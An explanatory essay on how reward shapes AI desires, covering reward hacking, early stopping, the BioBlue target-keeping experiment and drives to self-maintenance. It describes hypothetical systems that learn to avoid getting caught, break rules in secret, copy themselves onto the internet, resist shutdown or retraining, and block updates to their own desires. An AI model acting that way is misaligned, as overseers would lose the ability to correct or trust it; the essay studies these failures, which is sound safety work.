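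Language models show a milder form of the problem during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a model's answers keep scoring higher on the network that predicts raters' preferences, while their real quality levels off and then falls. Retraining that network on new human judgments slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. Methods that don't use a separate network have a similar problem when developers let the model move far from where it started.

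A lasting drive anchors values only to what it rewards, and for as long as it lasts, it pushes the system to exploit any mistake in the reward. Human drives have loopholes too. Artificial sweeteners, for example, satisfy the desire for sweetness without sugar's calories. But people find and use such loopholes slowly, and mostly can't reshape the world to exploit them.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests relying less on the reward function and more on upbringing. The reward function would only give a system its first inclinations, and people would then teach it as they teach children, before it became too capable to teach. The commenter points out that experience can teach a learner to associate almost anything with reward, as Pavlov's dogs showed.

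Byrnes agrees that experience matters but doubts that its lessons would last. A mouse that has learned to get excited at the smell of cheese soon unlearns it if the smell stops leading to cheese. He argues that a system that keeps learning would unlearn its upbringing in the same way once it was in a world that nobody had designed to teach it. He also thinks that every reward function in the published research is so flawed that no upbringing could make up for it. The result from the learner whose caregiver left supports his claim that lessons fade, although that learner's world had only 25 squares.

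### If the reshaping stops

One way to keep an AI system's values in place is to stop updating its desires while it goes on learning facts. In 2023 Byrnes proposed finding the concept of human flourishing inside a trained system and manually making it a very strong desire. The developers would then prevent further changes to the system's desires, or at least make sure that this one never faded and no other grew as strong.

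If developers let reward shape an assistant's desires and then stop the learning, the result can depend on the order in which its experiences happened to come. Suppose an assistant starts with a value of 0 for candour and meets twenty users. Ten welcome candour, giving a reward of +5 each time, and ten resent it, giving −2. With α at 0.1, an assistant that meets the welcoming users first reaches about 3.3 and then falls to about −0.2. One that meets the resentful users first falls to −1.3 and then rises to 2.8. If learning stops there, the first assistant slightly dislikes candour and the second is committed to it, although both had the same twenty experiences. If both kept learning from an even mixture of users, their values would end up fluctuating around 1.5, and the order of the first twenty would soon stop mattering.

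Byrnes calls this dependence on history a minor danger, though he admits it makes a system harder to predict. When a system's desires closely match a reward function, developers can at least study the function and ask what it would reward. He worries more that fixed concepts will extend badly to new situations, as with the blissful treatment that one system recommended and another warned against. That worry is the main reason he has become more pessimistic about his 2023 plan.

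Researchers disagree about how bad such a failure would be. Some expect a catastrophe, while others expect a system that makes philosophical errors and gives people a good future that falls well short of what it might have been. Byrnes leans towards catastrophe. He thinks many of our common-sense ideas about what is good are confused and won't survive a better understanding of the world, though he describes this as a vibe with little argument behind it.

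### Why there may be no right time to stop

If too much updating leads to specification gaming and too little leaves a system's values to chance, developers could try stopping somewhere in between. Early stopping is a standard technique in machine learning. A network often learns the broad pattern in its data before the accidental details, so developers halt training before it learns the details. Similarly, a system might first learn to want what its designers intended and only later discover the loopholes.

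Byrnes doubts that desires form in this order. Suppose the designers want a system not to mislead people, and people punish it when they notice that it has. They notice only some of the time, so the system learns not to get caught. The desire to avoid getting caught is no more complicated than the intended one, since both require the system to keep track of what people believe. Byrnes expects the system to learn it first, because it is directly tied to something the system can observe, people's annoyance. If so, there is no early period in which the system wants to be honest, and stopping sooner only preserves a weaker form of the wrong desire.

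In the comments, another reader suggests that a system would mislead people because it had some other goal and saw that misleading them without getting caught was a good way to achieve it. It wouldn't need to dislike getting caught. Byrnes thinks both can happen. For example, someone training for a marathon may avoid stubbing her toe because an injury would slow her down, but she also just doesn't like stubbing her toe. Early stopping fails whether the system dislikes getting caught or avoids it only to achieve another goal.

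Developers already limit how much reward training can change a language model, usually by penalising it for behaving too differently from the original model. Byrnes considers this a separate matter, because the penalty restrains behaviour, and a person's desires can change a lot before her behaviour does. He also expects powerful systems to need strategies nobody has seen before, which such a penalty would discourage.

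### Learning only when someone is there

Byrnes finds it more promising to stop some updates and allow others. He gives the example of human compassion, which he says updates only when other people are present.

Suppose, for example, that a person thinks about a friend in hospital. Her brain's learned prediction that someone is there triggers her compassion, and it starts at its full strength of 1. Her innate detectors output 0 because no face or voice is present. If α were always 0.1, the prediction would fall to about 0.35 after ten such thoughts, and she would hardly care about anyone out of sight. If α is 0.1 in company and 0 when she is alone, the prediction stays at 1 however often she thinks about her friend.

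Byrnes contrasts her with an AI system in a laboratory that breaks small rules without getting caught. Its reward depends only on what people can see, so each undetected violation brings a reward and no penalty. Over time the system learns that breaking rules in secret is generally a good idea, and it may eventually do something far more serious, such as copying itself onto the internet. Nobody would notice if Byrnes pressed the button that trades a planet of aliens for a bubble tea, either, but it would still feel bad to him.

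A commenter objects that Byrnes overstates the role of compassion in good behaviour. The commenter guesses that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep pressing the button, and that the rest may behave well largely because they need other people to survive and because the police tend to catch those who go too far. Byrnes agrees, and says he uses human kindness only as proof that a learner can be kind. But an AI system might not need other people and might be hard to catch, so compassion would have to restrain it without those other incentives.

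It is also unclear how to copy the arrangement. Byrnes says his sketch of it is oversimplified, and most AI systems never meet anyone in person. A developer would have to decide what counts as a person's presence in a text conversation, where a fraudster with a sad story looks much like someone in trouble. If learning is switched on for both, the fraudster will also influence what the system learns about when to be compassionate.

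### Can current systems hold a target?

Most bodily drives, unlike ratings, have a target. Food is rewarding until we have had enough and then becomes unpleasant. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) argues that goals with a target make an AI system safer, because going far past the target harms what the system was trying to look after.

Targets also encourage balance. Suppose a system is 10 units short of its target for each of two things and has 10 units to distribute. If its reward is the number of units it hands out, every split is equally good. If it is trying to reduce the sum of the squared shortfalls, an equal split is better than giving everything to one, because it leaves a total of 50 (5² + 5²) instead of 100 (10² + 0²).

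A target doesn't rule out extreme behaviour, though. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that a machine asked to make exactly a million paperclips could keep checking its count for ever. A system can always become a little more certain that it has met its target, and it may gather a lot of resources to do so.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep to targets at all. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four tasks, and each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the rules, the current state, and the full history of its actions and rewards, then replied with one or two whole numbers.

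The simplest task was to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. The model could add to the quantity but not reduce it. It earned 1 point for each unit it added, but when the quantity was more than 10 units away from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded and could wait when the quantity was too high.

With two such quantities, both models sometimes lost control of one, even though the two were independent. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity close to its target throughout but added more and more to the second. On step 99 it added 325 units, which left the second quantity 10,984 above its target. Under the task's rules, the model gained 325 points for consumption on that step and lost 109,840. In another run, the same model managed both quantities well for 41 steps before overshooting.

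In the third task, the models divided up to 10 units per step between two goals, and each additional unit earned fewer points as that goal's total grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run sensibly, but from the eleventh step it gave everything to the first goal. By the last step, ten more units there earned about 0.9 points, while the same units would have earned about 6.3 on the neglected goal. The model was also losing 460 points a step to a penalty for imbalance. Telling the models to keep the goals balanced helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

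The last task was to harvest a resource that grows back faster when more of it is left. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation, although it could have taken 5 at every step without shrinking the stock.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked through the runs by hand and chose not to report overall failure rates, so their study shows that these failures happen but gives little idea of how often. Some runs went well throughout, and Pihlakas and colleagues write in their online summary that a model that goes wrong usually doesn't recover. Both models were also small ones from 2024, and newer models have kept to a goal much better in the simulated investment fund.

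Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. The models may fall back on maximising because their training added up different rewards in a simple sum, which would teach them that more is always better. Or they may be copying their own recent actions. The runaway example fits copying fairly well, because the amounts went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and were still rising by fives near the end, as they would if the model were continuing a sequence.

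The experiment also didn't give the models a drive like an animal's. An animal that overeats feels sick and learns from it. The models' weights were fixed, so a penalty of 109,840 was only a number in the text, and a model could continue the same behavior after receiving it. BioBlue is evidence that describing a drive to a language model may not be enough to make it behave as if it had one. It doesn't test what would happen if the penalty changed the weights.

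### A drive to stay in working order

A robot built to maintain itself may resist being switched off. Suppose its battery is at 80, its set point is 100, and its reward function counts being switched off as a battery level of 0. If drive is the squared distance from the set point and reward is the reduction in drive, switching the robot off for retraining raises its drive from 400 to 10,000, which gives a reward of −9,600. The robot would then have a strong reason to avoid retraining.

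Sarma and Hay quote a principle from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that seems to forbid such a design. Russell says a machine should have no purpose except to realise human values, and "no innate desire to protect itself". Mammals, which are the design's starting point, have a strong drive to protect themselves. The design is compatible with the principle if the system treats fear as a fact about the people it serves and doesn't become afraid itself, but then fear isn't one of its drives.

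Designers could also leave shutdown out of the reward function, so that the robot isn't penalized for being off. That would remove one motive for resisting shutdown, but a robot with any long-term goal might still resist, because it can't pursue the goal while it is off and retraining might change the goal.

In answer, Man and Damasio suggest two provisional rules for a well-behaved robot. It should feel good, and it should feel empathy, so that other people's pain would affect it much as its own does. Empathy might well stop the robot from hurting an engineer who came to switch it off. It is less clear that empathy would make the robot cooperate, since plenty of kind people would refuse to let someone rewrite their personality. And if the engineers had come because the robot's empathy was faulty, they couldn't rely on that empathy to make it cooperate.

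### Removing the drive

People are largely stuck with their drives, but an AI system that could edit its own code might not be. Byrnes points out that brain surgery is much harder than changing a program. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines a system that builds a button to pause each update to its desires, inspect it, and undo it before it takes effect. If the system undid every update, the drive would still produce reward but would no longer keep the system's values in place.

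A system might instead permanently set its own reward to the maximum, which researchers call wireheading. Byrnes counts this as another form of specification gaming.

Whether a system would want to remove a drive probably depends on what the drive has led it to want. The man in the earlier example would happily wear a mask to avoid a bad smell, and most people would take a pill that cured them of toothache for good. But a mother who lies awake worrying about her son would probably refuse a pill that stopped her caring about him, because she wants him to be all right and can see that she would look after him less well if she didn't care. An AI system might leave its compassion unedited for the same reason, if that compassion had already led it to want people to do well in the future.

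But she refuses the pill because she agrees with what her attachment makes her want. Developers would most need a drive to hold when the system's reasoning had led it to disagree with what the drive makes it want. By then, the system might want to be rid of the drive, as a person wants to be rid of a toothache.

Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution, but he points out that a system's power to block changes to its desires is sometimes good. If the system already has the desires its designers hoped for and the reward function has a loophole, blocking updates would keep the reward from changing those desires. But the same power would also stop the designers from correcting bad desires.
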